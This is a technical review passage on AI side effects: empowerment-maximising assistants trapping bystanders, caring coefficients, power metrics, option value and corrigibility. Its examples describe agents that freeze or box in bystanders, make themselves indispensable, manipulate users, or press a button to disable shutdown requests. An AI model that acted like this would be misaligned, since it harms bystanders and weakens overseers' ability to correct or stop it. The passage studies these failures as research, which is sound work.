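An assistant that can undo its changes may still leave the bystander trapped. In the hallway layout, the assistant could pull the box back but never did, because the user's empowerment was no higher with the hallway open. For the bystander, the block was effectively permanent. The penalties in "The case for measuring the agent's own options" wouldn't necessarily help, since the assistant can still reverse the push.

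Freezing is the most direct of the four. In the first version of the study, the assistant used the freeze action more and more as training went on, although no one had rewarded it for freezing anyone. The more it did so, the more the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. This is probably because a moving bystander sometimes gets in the user's way, which makes the results of the user's actions less predictable. A frozen bystander interferes less, so the user's actions carry more information.

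The first version also tested whether conflicting goals caused the harm by giving the user and bystander different goals. The bystander was still disempowered. An office assistant could disempower one colleague while helping another, even if the two have no quarrel, simply because they share a corridor.

### Adding the bystander to the reward

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's options too. Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment and trace the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but the two papers use the name for different quantities.

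Van der Heiden and colleagues were training teams of agents, which tend to learn what to expect from their training partners and then fail when a partner does something else. They added a bonus for how much influence all the agents' actions, taken together, could have on the next state:

E_joint(s) = max I(all agents' actions; next state)

Yang and colleagues instead calculate a separate figure for each person and add the two:

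E_sum(s) = I(user's actions; user's later state) + I(bystander's actions; bystander's later state)

A door with two levers shows the difference. The door opens if exactly one of two people pulls, and each person treats the other as acting at random. Whatever one person does, the door opens half the time, so neither has any influence alone. If each person's state includes whether the door is open, the sum of their individual influence is zero. Together they can decide whether it opens, so the joint figure is one bit. The team measure therefore counts control that people have only if they cooperate, which makes sense for a team but less so for a user and a stranger. If the assistant is one of the agents, the measure also includes its actions, so a robot that controlled everything by itself could score well.

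The original tests were all cooperative. The agents shared a single reward, so none could gain at another's expense. In one test, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. They succeeded in 80.5% of episodes with a standard training method and 95.9% with the joint bonus, and the collision rate fell from 53.3% to 13.3%. In a driving simulator with three cars, the bonus cut collisions at junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%. Van der Heiden and colleagues left tests with partners the agents hadn't trained with, such as humans, for later work.

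Yang and colleagues tried their version on a harder case. They made 110 variations of the hallway layout by moving the goal and a key that a person must pick up before the goal counts, without changing the walls, boxes or starting positions. The ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box. The rate also happens to be 96%, but it describes one floor plan chosen because it has a bottleneck, so it isn't comparable with the 27% to 56% for generated layouts.

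The joint assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. An appendix to the first version seems to swap the two groups, with 51 layouts where empowerment increased and 55 where it didn't, which would make the share 48%, still about half.

The improvements were small. Where the bystander's empowerment went up, it ended 2.08% above its level with a random assistant. Elsewhere it ended 0.59% below that level, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Joint empowerment therefore mostly left the bystander about as empowered as a random assistant would have. That is still far better than being shut in a hallway, and the bystander's reward was significantly higher than with the ordinary assistant.

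The user's reward fell significantly. In the original hallway layout, though, both people had more empowerment and reward with the joint assistant than with a random one. The user lost part of the extra help, some of which had harmed the bystander.

Yang and colleagues hadn't expected the method to work as well as it did. At first they treated the user's lower reward as a serious objection, since an assistant exists to help its user. In the revised paper, they instead suggest that an assistant which accepts a lower reward for its user may be better aligned with the values of society. They leave the question of whose interests should count to later research.

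The experiment also can't show how much the user has to lose for the bystander to be protected, because the sum gives both people the same weight. If the bystander's empowerment has weight w instead, then with the invented numbers from the hallway, pushing the box scores 3 + w · 1 and stepping aside scores 3 + w · 3, so the assistant steps aside for any w above zero. A tiny weight is enough when the harmless option is just as good for the user, and the user loses nothing. Larger weights matter only when the two people's options conflict. An equal weight is hard to defend as protection in those cases, because the assistant would still take three bits from the bystander to give the user 3.1. Other formulas, such as the one by Heitzig and Potham, give more weight to whoever has less.

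There is also a practical difficulty, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Calculating a bystander's empowerment requires knowing what that bystander can do, so the designer needs a list of possible actions for everyone who might walk past.

Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mobile robot to reach its own destination while maintaining the empowerment of the people around it. People's travel times fell, and participants in a user study considered the robot more social than robots using other advanced methods. However, the robot had no user whose options it was trying to enlarge. Everyone in the experiment was a bystander, so the robot never had to choose between a user and a bystander.

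### What the measurements miss

The study measures empowerment over three steps, which is short even for a five-by-five grid and too short to detect the loss of the storeroom key.

The estimation method narrows the measure further by counting only the influence of the person's first action. For each action the person could take first, the program simulates many futures in which the person takes that action and then everybody, including the person, moves at random. The program records where the person ends up, then calculates how much information the first action carries about that final cell.

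A person in a long corridor can step left, step right or wait. The table compares the original definition of empowerment, which counts everything the person could do in three steps, with this estimate, assuming nobody moves the box.

| Corridor | Cells within three steps | Original definition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open in both directions | 7 | 2.81 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Box in the third cell to the right | 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.31 bits |
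| Box in the next cell to the right | 4 | 2.00 bits | 0.09 bits |

Two random steps obscure most of the first step's effect, so the estimate mainly reflects whether something is right beside the person. It is therefore much more sensitive to an assistant that boxes a bystander in closely than to one that cuts off the far end of a building.

It also departs from the definition, which makes the bystander's disempowerment depend on the policy the assistant has learned. When the program simulates the future, the assistant acts at random, so the estimate misses its habits, whether helpful or obstructive. An assistant that stands in a doorway and always moves aside gets the same estimate as one that never lets anybody through. The estimate does reflect lasting changes, such as a box in a hallway, because the simulations start from the state that the trained assistant has brought about. It is hard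 to say whether missing the habits makes the published percentages too high or too low.

The reference assistant raises a similar problem, because the study compares the trained assistant with a random one rather than with none. Suppose a bystander would have 3.0 bits with no assistant, 2.6 with a random one, and 2.8 with the trained one. The trained assistant's presence leaves the bystander worse off, but the study wouldn't count them as disempowered. This matters most in the set-up where the assistant can freeze people, since a random assistant will sometimes freeze them too.

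The simulated people don't learn to deal with the assistant. In the first version, they learned alongside an assistant that moved at random, and stopped learning before the real one began training. In the revision, they use a standard path-planning method, which can find a way round a box but can't anticipate where the next box will go. A real bystander would complain to the user or wait until the robot was busy elsewhere. Either could reduce the harm, although a bystander in a hospital bed might not be able to do either.

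The choice of layouts probably pushes the rates up. The user always starts with few options and has much to gain, while the bystander starts with a clear path and has much to lose. Yang and colleagues say they chose this setup for their first examples to show the strongest contrast, and that disempowerment doesn't strictly require a trapped user. Still, the 27% to 56% rates come from layouts built around a user who can be trapped. They aren't estimates for homes or hospitals, where nobody knows how common such situations are.

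The statistical tests of joint empowerment also need some care because the 106 layouts share one set of walls and starting positions. They are closer to one floor plan examined 106 times than to 106 independent cases, so very small p-values are weak evidence about other buildings.

### Later versions

The central finding has stayed the same through the revisions, but the claims around it have changed. In the conference abstract, Yang and colleagues reported extensions of empowerment that let an assistant empower one person without harming another. By November 2025, they reported that the remedy came "at the cost of the user's reward".

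The first version relied on hand-designed examples, one for each level of ability, and found the effect with all four goal-agnostic rewards it tried. The revision broadened the experiments by replacing most of those examples with generated layouts, changing the simulated people from learners to planners, and adding the assistant that knows the user's goal. The effect persisted, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on one way of modelling people. However, an empowerment-maximising assistant harmed the bystander in only about a quarter to a half of the generated layouts, compared with nearly every variation of the hallway.

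In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues still described the study as a recent preprint. They cite only the range of 27% to 56%, which is the right one for a paper about assistants that maximise empowerment. There is no sign yet of an independent replication. One would need little computing, since training one assistant on one layout takes about three minutes on a single graphics card. It would be more informative to put real people in both roles and ask the bystanders what they could no longer do.

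## The case for counting everyone affected

Yang and colleagues removed most of the harm to the bystander in their hallway by adding that person's empowerment to the assistant's reward. Two other groups have more general ways to include everyone an agent affects. Researchers at the University of Toronto add other people's prospects to the agent's reward, with a weight that sets how much those prospects count. Heitzig and Potham replace the agent's reward with a measure of how much power people have.

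### Caring coefficients

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) divides the problem into two stages. First, the agent does its job alone and stops. Then other people use the same place, behaving as they would have anyway. The agent can't negotiate with them or make them cooperate, so it can only choose the state it leaves things in. A robot that cleans a house while the residents are out is roughly in this position.

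Let V(x) be the total reward other people can expect if the agent stops in state x. The agent doesn't know exactly what they want, so it has a list of possible functions V, each with a probability P(V). An entry can stand for a particular person or for one of several things the same person might want. At every step the agent receives α₁ · r, where r is the reward for its own task. On the last step it also receives

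γ · α₂ · F(x)

where F(x) sums up how well the others can expect to do. The weights α₁ and α₂ are the "caring coefficients". An agent with α₂ = 0 ignores everyone else, and one with α₁ = 0 ignores its own task. F can take several forms:

- Average: F(x) = Σ P(V) · V(x)
- Worst case: F(x) = the lowest V(x) among all functions with P(V) > 0
- No loss: F(x) = Σ P(V) · min(V(x), V(x₀)), where x₀ is the state in which the agent started

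With the average, the agent earns reward for helping people as well as for not harming them, and a large gain under one function can outweigh a loss under another. The no-loss formula doesn't reward improvements, so one person's gain can't offset another's loss.

The published version of the paper, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), compares the formulas in a small world where six people come in through different doors to play with the same doll. The agent, one of the six, goes first. The average formula leads it to leave the doll close to most of the others, while the worst-case formula leads it to put the doll where the farthest person has the shortest possible walk. The no-loss formula leads it to leave the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things harder for the sixth person. An agent with a bonus for its own future tasks, modelled on the method of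 Krakovna and colleagues, leaves the doll at its own door, and an agent with no bonus takes the doll away.

A designer can also give each person i a separate coefficient αᵢ and use either a weighted sum or the worst-off person's score:

Σᵢ αᵢ · Vᵢ(x)  or  minᵢ αᵢ · Vᵢ(x)

Here Vᵢ(x) is already an average over the things person i might want, so the worst-off formula differs from the worst-case one. Suppose Ann will score either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and Ben is sure to score 4. The worst case is Ann's 0, but her average is 5, so Ben is the worst-off person.

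Raising a person's coefficient in the worst-off formula can also give them less protection, which is the opposite of the intended effect. If Ann scores 4 and Ben scores 6, the agent looks after Ann. Doubling Ann's coefficient raises her weighted score to 8, and the agent now looks after Ben. In the Toronto gridworlds, each step subtracts a point, so scores are negative and a higher coefficient gives a person more protection.

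Negative scores can also give the agent a reason never to finish. If everyone who comes later will have a negative total, the agent can avoid the last-step penalty by stalling forever. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen when γ = 1, the agent's own reward is negative at every step, and the agent is always able to finish, because its own negative rewards would then add up without limit if it stalled.

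With γ = 1, the future-task bonus that Krakovna and colleagues proposed is a special case of the average formula, in which the agent expects only itself to come next. The general formula still isn't quite a measure of options because V, like effective empowerment, depends on what people usually do. A longer list of things people might want brings the formula closer to counting what they could do.

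### Kitchens, keys and a fence

The 2022 paper tests the average formula in a simulated kitchen, where the agent cooks first and a person cooks afterwards. The table shows how many more steps each takes than if they did their own task from the starting state without considering anyone else.

| Scenario | No bonus | Bonus for the agent's own future tasks | Bonus for the next person's task |
|---|---|---|---|
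| Salad | agent 0, next person can't finish | agent 1, next person 0 | agent 1, next person 0 |
| Peanut | agent 0, next person can't finish | agent 1, next person can't finish | agent 2, next person 0 |
| Salt | agent 0, next person can't finish | agent 1, next person 1 | agent 1, next person 0 |
| Cookies | agent 0, next person 0 | agent 1, next person −2 | agent 1, next person −2 |

In the salad scenario, the food spoils for everyone if the agent leaves the fridge open, so the agent's own options are a good proxy for other people's. They are a poor proxy when the next person has different needs or abilities. After cooking with peanuts, the agent only has to clean the kitchen to use it again, but the next person has an allergy and needs it disinfected. A tall agent may put the salt on a top shelf that the next person is slow to reach. In the cookies scenario, the agent uses one step to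 turn on the oven, which saves the next person two steps. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed the scenarios to illustrate these differences, and the agent knew exactly what the next person wanted.

Craft World, a simulated workshop, includes a situation more like the storeroom key example. Two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. An agent loses a point at every step, and another 100 if it can't finish. In the version where both agents are in the workshop at once, only the first agent learns, and it receives its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's.

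| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The selfish agent leaves with the key. If the first agent returns it, it loses one point and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key as soon as α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, losing eight points itself and saving the second agent eight.

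In another version, the second agent arrived after the first had left. With a high coefficient, the first agent also carried extra materials to the factory for its successor, which lowered the two agents' average reward. This follows from the formula, because the agent maximises the plain total when both coefficients are 1, and above that it counts a step saved for someone else as worth more than a step of its own.

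The mail room experiment counts what people could do instead of what they will get. Each of five people might want to collect a package, which requires a key that the agent can leave in one of three places. The agent's bonus is α₂ times the share of people who can reach the key.

| α₂ | Where the agent leaves the key | People who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
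| 25 | Common area | 100% |

Each step loses the agent one point, so with a coefficient of 5 it will take up to two extra steps to include another 40% of the people, but at most one more to include the last person. That person can enter only the common area, so whether they get a package depends on a number the designer chose. The worst-off formula wouldn't necessarily help, because it scores Room 2 no higher than Room 1 when both exclude someone. If the common area is too far away, the agent leaves the key in Room 1 and three people get no package.

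Caring about one person can also restrict another. In a third experiment, three agents walk from the same start to the same exit. The second has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The first agent learns, and gives itself and the third agent a coefficient of 1. It tramples the garden if its coefficient for the gardener is 0 and walks around if the coefficient is 1. At 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the long way too. The third agent has no say in this, even though its own coefficient is still 1. Stopping the third agent from crossing is worth 20 times the gardener's coefficient to the first agent, so the fence can be worth building only if that coefficient is above 2.5.

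### Other people's goals and plans

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues apply the idea to symbolic planning, in which a state is a list of true facts and an action adds or removes some of them. They distinguish two kinds of harm. An agent blocks a goal if another party could have achieved it before the agent acted but can't afterwards by any sequence of actions. It blocks a plan if the other party's intended way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if there is another way. In either case, the agent looks for a plan that minimizes the total weight of the goals or plans it blocks.

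In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. If the truck drives straight to its factory, it blocks all three listed goals, two of a beaver's and one of a raccoon's. The truck can clean as many as three squares, and choosing them well reduces the number of blocked goals to one. The raccoon can then still reach the fountain, but not by its planned route, so two of the three plans remain blocked.

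The weights can represent how likely each goal is, in which case the agent minimises the chance of hindering whoever acts next. They can also represent how important each goal is, which lets the agent protect people's freedom to choose goals that nobody expects.

The researchers tested 12 planning problems. The totals below leave out two that only add irrelevant objects to another.

| The agent's plan | Others' plans blocked, out of 52 | Others' goals blocked, out of 27 |
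|---|---|---|
| Only reaches its own goal | 40 | 6 |
| Changes as few facts as possible | 33 | 4 |
| Blocks as few plans as possible | 11 | not reported |
| Blocks as few goals as possible | not reported | 1 |

Changing as little as possible is a poor substitute for considering other people. In one problem, the plan that changed the least blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. But considering other people takes longer. Finding the plans that blocked the fewest goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, plus up to 17 seconds of preparation, while ordinary planning took half a second or less.

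These methods account for what people can physically do, but people may also need information. If the storeroom robot hangs the key on a different hook, a colleague can still reach it but may not know where it is. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the approach to some effects on what others know or believe, and describes avoiding the harmful ones as a remaining and important challenge.

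In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the other parties' goals or values. An earlier method tries to do without them. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman have a robot imagine swapping places with another party and estimate how well it would do there itself. The robot then maximises

β · (its own value) + (1 − β) · (its value in the other's place)

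where β measures selfishness. They tested it in a room where a robot and a cat can injure each other. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and didn't survive as long, because an injured cat leaves the room and is no longer a danger. Swapping places works for harms that robot and cat share. It wouldn't tell a robot without allergies to disinfect the kitchen.

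### From goals to power

Heitzig and Potham start from possible goals, so the robot doesn't have to guess which ones people have. They published the first version of their measure in August 2025, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and revised the theory in August 2026. The calculation has three steps.

A goal g is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. A person's capability to attain it from state x is

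C(x; g) = 1 if x is in g, and otherwise γ · E[C(x′; g)]

where x′ is the next state. This is the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. Reachability assumes the person makes the best possible choices, whereas C uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and what they expect from each other.

The second step combines a person's capabilities into individual power, measured in bits:

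I(x) = log₂ Σ_g C(x; g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is above 1 so that reliable choices count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two goals and be sure of success then has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while someone with four goals and a 50% chance at each has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Power can also be negative. If each of eight outcomes happens with probability 1/8 whatever a person does, they have −3 bits, compared with 3 bits for someone who can freely choose any of the eight.

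The third step adds people together:

P(x) = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξ·Iₕ(x))

where h runs over people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula dislikes inequality. With ξ = 1, two people who share six bits in different ways get these totals:

| One person's power | The other's | Sum of 2^(−I) | Total P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 4 bits | 2 bits | 0.31 | 1.68 |
| 5 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 | 0.91 |
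| 6 bits | 0 bits | 1.02 | −0.02 |

If a person is sure to attain any goal they choose, 2^(−I) is one divided by the number of goals they can choose from. In the storeroom, with an operator, a colleague and one goal per cell, the sum is 1/10 + 1/10 when the key is on the hook, for a total of 2.32. If the robot lets only the operator use the key, the sum is 1/10 + 1/6 and the total falls to 1.91.

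The formula also deals with control over other people, which the operator-centred methods handled poorly. Suppose each of the operator's 20 goals specifies a cell for the operator and a room for the colleague. While the colleague moves freely and is equally likely to be in either room, the operator has a 50% chance of achieving each goal, which gives log₂(20 × 0.25) = 2.32 bits. The colleague cares only about which of the ten cells they are in and has 3.32 bits. If the robot helps the operator decide which room the colleague stays in, the operator's figure rises to 4.32 bits. The colleague's falls to 1.32, because they can now use each cell only half the time. The bits add up to 5.64 either way, so an agent that maximised the plain sum would have no reason to refuse to help. Heitzig and Potham's total falls from 1.74 to 1.15, so an agent that maximised it would have a reason to refuse.

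### The last bit of choice

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 because it protects a person's last binary choice. Taking someone from one bit to zero raises their term in the sum from 1/2 to 1. Another person who already has at least one bit contributes 1/2 or less, so even unlimited power for them can't make up the difference. The 2026 paper generalises this to k other people with one bit each. No increase in their power can compensate for the loss if

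k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, this protects a person from being outweighed by only one other. Suppose three people have one bit each. If the robot takes away one person's last choice and gives the other two three bits each, the total rises from −0.58 to −0.32. ξ has to be about 10 to protect someone against a thousand others, and about 33 to protect them against everybody on Earth. With a value that high, the total depends almost entirely on the least powerful person.

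Losses above the last bit are easier to offset. With ξ = 1, the robot can make up for taking one of a person's 20 options by giving two more to someone else who has 20, or five more to someone who has 40.

The formula doesn't give bystanders a veto either. In the hallway example, which uses invented numbers, the user starts with one reachable cell and the bystander with eight. Stepping aside gives both of them eight cells and scores 2. Pushing the box leaves the bystander with two cells and scores 0.68. Doing nothing scores −0.17 because the user is still trapped. If stepping aside were impossible, the robot would therefore push the box.

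The preference for equality has limits too. Heitzig and Potham show that the robot will usually divide a resource evenly between two people, unless power rises very steeply with the amount a person receives. For example, if two people each need a full bus fare to go anywhere and there is only one fare, splitting it helps neither of them, so the robot gives it all to one.

### Why more choices can mean less power

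An agent that maximises ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham's robot stops earlier, because people choose less reliably from long lists. In their model, a person picks the item they want from a menu of k with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β now measures how reliable the person is. The person's power is highest at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2 that is 19 items:

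| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

The best menu is still so long that the person fails to get what they want almost half the time. With ζ = 2, the success rate at the best length is always close to one half, even for a more reliable person, because the robot gives them a longer menu. Raising ζ to 10 would shorten the original person's menu to two items, and they would nearly always succeed. The suggested value of ζ makes the range of the power scale symmetrical, but it may not suit people who would rather have five dependable choices than 19 unreliable ones.

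### What has been derived and what has been tested

Most of the case for this measure is mathematical. Heitzig and Potham list conditions that a measure of power should satisfy, and prove that only certain formulas meet them. They require the total across people to treat everyone alike, rise whenever anyone's power rises, stay the same when someone with unlimited power joins, and rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. These and some more technical conditions leave only the formula for P, with ξ still free. A reader who rejects one of the conditions has no reason to accept the formula. Heitzig and Potham say that some of the conditions may seem extreme, especially the strong aversion to inequality.

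The only experiment is in the 2025 version. A robot shared a gridworld with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This supports the measure of individual power but doesn't test fairness, because with one human and ξ = 1 the total is that person's power. The 2026 paper contains no experiments and leaves tests to a planned separate publication.

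Heitzig and Potham also predict some less welcome behaviour. The robot might encourage people to hold false beliefs about each other if that would help them coordinate, because the measure rewards attaining goals but doesn't reward being well informed. They suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others and what the robot believes.

### Who sets the weights

Whoever configures the agent uses caring coefficients to decide how much each person matters compared with the others, and the mathematics doesn't rule out bad choices. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that the coefficients could make unfair treatment systematic, and that someone could set them to make the agent deliberately harm people. Heitzig and Potham remove part of this discretion by using the same formula for everyone, but someone still has to choose ξ.

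The weights matter less when considering others requires little sacrifice. In Craft World, returning the key was so easy and helped so much that the agent behaved the same way for any coefficient between 0.011 and 1. Two designers whose coefficients differed by a factor of 50 could have built agents that behaved identically. The mail room and the garden are harder cases because someone has to give up something significant.

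The caring formulas also need a common scale. In the garden, someone had to decide that a trampled flower bed is as bad as 20 extra steps. If a designer records one person's rewards in units half as large, that person's numbers all double, which has the same effect as doubling their coefficient. The Toronto researchers call this a classic philosophical problem and say suitable corrections may be hard to find.

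Heitzig and Potham avoid rewards of different sizes by measuring the capability to attain each goal, which is always between 0 and 1. But the comparison between people then depends on the list of goals, and which goals belong on it is a separate dispute. If the list splits each of one person's goals into four finer ones, all attainable, that person gains two bits of power without being able to do anything new. The formula then protects them less because their measured power is higher.

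### Who is on the list

"Everyone affected" has no obvious boundary. In 2021, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues wanted agents to consider even the climate and waterways, but the published version of their paper refers mainly to people. Klassen and colleagues count a beaver and a raccoon. Heitzig and Potham count humans, and expect that large-scale uses will raise questions about who counts as human and how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist (population ethics).

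Their formula has this problem too. Every additional person with finite power adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers the score. Two people with three bits of power each score 2, and three such people score 1.42. If the agent could influence who was on the list, it could raise its score by removing people. Dividing the sum by the number of people would correct this example, but removing the least powerful person would then raise the score. The designer therefore has to fix the list in advance and prevent the agent from changing it, and people whom nobody thought to include get no protection.

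### What the operator gives up

In the kitchen and in Craft World, the agent took an extra step or two to be considerate. Yang and colleagues found a larger downside: the user's reward fell significantly when the assistant also took the bystander into account. In Heitzig and Potham's main proposal, the robot follows its operator's instructions only because doing so gives people power.

In an appendix, they mention that the agent could instead serve its operator as usual, but only through actions that aren't expected to reduce people's total power in the long run. This would put the operator first within limits, much as the rules of AI companies do. However, the limit protects the total and not each person. In the hallway, pushing the box raises the total from −0.17 to 0.68, so the agent may push it even when it could have stepped aside. By contrast, the no-loss formula would count what the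 bystander loses and ignore what the user gains. An agent with a high enough coefficient for the bystander would never push the box, even if that left the user trapped in the corner.

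## The case for protecting the people who will oversee the agent later

The formulas for counting everyone affected include next month's supervisor as just one more person, though that person should arguably get priority. By next month, people will know more about where the agent's instructions were wrong, but they can't use an option that the agent has already destroyed. Economists worked out the value of such options in the 1970s, while studying whether to build on undeveloped land.

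### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, showed why uncertainty can be a reason to put off an irreversible choice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. An owner can develop a piece of land now or wait. Development is permanent, and the owner learns its future benefits only when the second period begins. The two choices are worth

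develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

wait: B₁(0) + E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in each period, 1 stands for developed land and 0 for preserved land, and θ (theta) is whatever the owner doesn't know yet. After waiting, the owner sees θ and takes the better of the two outcomes. An analyst who ignores this learning would pick whichever outcome looks better on average today. The difference is the option value:

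E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))] − max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)])

The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It is never negative, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk, because choosing with the information can't be worse on average than choosing without it. Fisher admits that cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had left this value out for generations.

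Suppose the storeroom's operator is deciding whether to have the agent throw out some old equipment. Throwing it out is worth 10 if nobody needs it and −10 if somebody does, and the operator thinks there is a 0.6 chance that nobody does. Throwing it out now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If a stocktake will soon settle the question, the operator can wait and throw the equipment out only if nobody needs it. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, or 5.4 after discounting by 0.9 for the delay. Without a stocktake, waiting would be worth only 1.8, so the information accounts for 3.6 of the 5.4.

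Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if whoever is deciding learns something and is still free to choose. An agent that postpones an irreversible step gains nothing for its overseers if nobody investigates, or if those who do can no longer give it orders. The argument is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When people can choose how much to do, and the benefits aren't proportional to the amount, uncertainty doesn't always favour holding back.

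### When the next person disagrees

Now suppose a new supervisor takes over before the stocktake. With probability q, they choose what the present operator would want, and otherwise they do the opposite. To the operator, waiting is then worth

0.9 × (0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q)) = 0.9 × (10q − 4)

This is more than 2 only if q is above about 0.62. An operator who expects less agreement than that does better by throwing the equipment out today.

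The successor sees it differently. Suppose that when the two disagree, their values are opposed, so an outcome worth 10 to one is worth −10 to the other, and that the chance of disagreement doesn't depend on the result of the stocktake. On average, waiting is then worth 0.9 × (4 + 2q) to the successor, and acting now is worth 4q − 2.

| Chance of agreement q | Operator, acting now | Operator, waiting | Successor, if the operator acts now | Successor, if the operator waits |
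|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.62 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | −1.8 | −1.2 | 4.0 |

The successor always wants the operator to wait. When q is below 0.62, the operator does not want to wait, so an agent has to favour one of them. The successor can also be the operator a year later, in which case q is the chance that the operator will still want what they want now.

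Disagreement can also come from a mistake, such as misreading the stocktake. Then the successor loses too, and the agent can help both by explaining the result. The hard case is a real difference in values. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about what people will want in future can be a powerful reason to conserve. Under some conditions, it has the same effect as discounting future benefits less. But the goal in that analysis is to satisfy future preferences, whatever they turn out to be. An operator who wants today's preferences to prevail may see the same uncertainty as a reason to act quickly.

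### Correction and shutdown

The option a later overseer can least afford to lose is stopping the agent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the situation as a sequence. The agent acts, a human decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the agent responds. The system, including any subagents it has built, then either shuts down or keeps running. The human's utility U depends on the result, with 0 as a neutral level. They require three things of the agent:

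- Obedience: if the human asks for shutdown, the whole system shuts down, even in situations where the human wouldn't normally ask.
- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off with the agent off.
- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

Together, vigilance, obedience and caution guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, which caution ensures is acceptable.

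Caution is meant to stop an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent takes over a building's heating so badly that the people inside are at −1 while it runs, but would be at −5 if it stopped. A vigilant person leaves it on. The agent is perfectly obedient, since nobody asks it to stop and it would stop if they did, but the people inside are still worse off than if it had never touched the heating.

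An agent could also shut down at the right moments without following anyone's instructions. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates a user into asking for the wrong thing, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what they asked. The chatbot shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user comes to want only to be obeyed, the chatbot's expected utility for them is −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

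Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive, in Turner's sense, for every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant. Their model has only one human, but a change of values and behaviour can also represent one overseer replacing another. If the agent meets these conditions, a new supervisor would do at least as well with the agent as by shutting it down, whatever they want. The guarantee no longer holds if the new supervisor pays less attention than the old one, which is a real risk at a handover.

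Designers can't apply the definition directly. Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility, and a designer who knew that could just tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human to help with vigilance. For caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus, so measures of the agent's own options could help make shutdown harmless.

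An older proposal, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being shut down so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. But such an agent may have no reason to keep an off-switch working if the switch has no other use, or to avoid building subagents that ignore the switch. A later overseer could therefore find that the switch doesn't work, even though the agent doesn't object to being shut down.

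### Goals that accept updates

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove an agent's reasons for resisting updates without needing to know what people want. An update is any change to the agent's goal, including shutdown, that people send through an approved channel. In one example, an agent heading to a target crosses a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables these requests. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse requests, it goes out of its way to press the button. If the designer rewards it for accepting them, it returns to the tile to trigger more.

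The construction has four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend time on the button.
2. Estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused every update.
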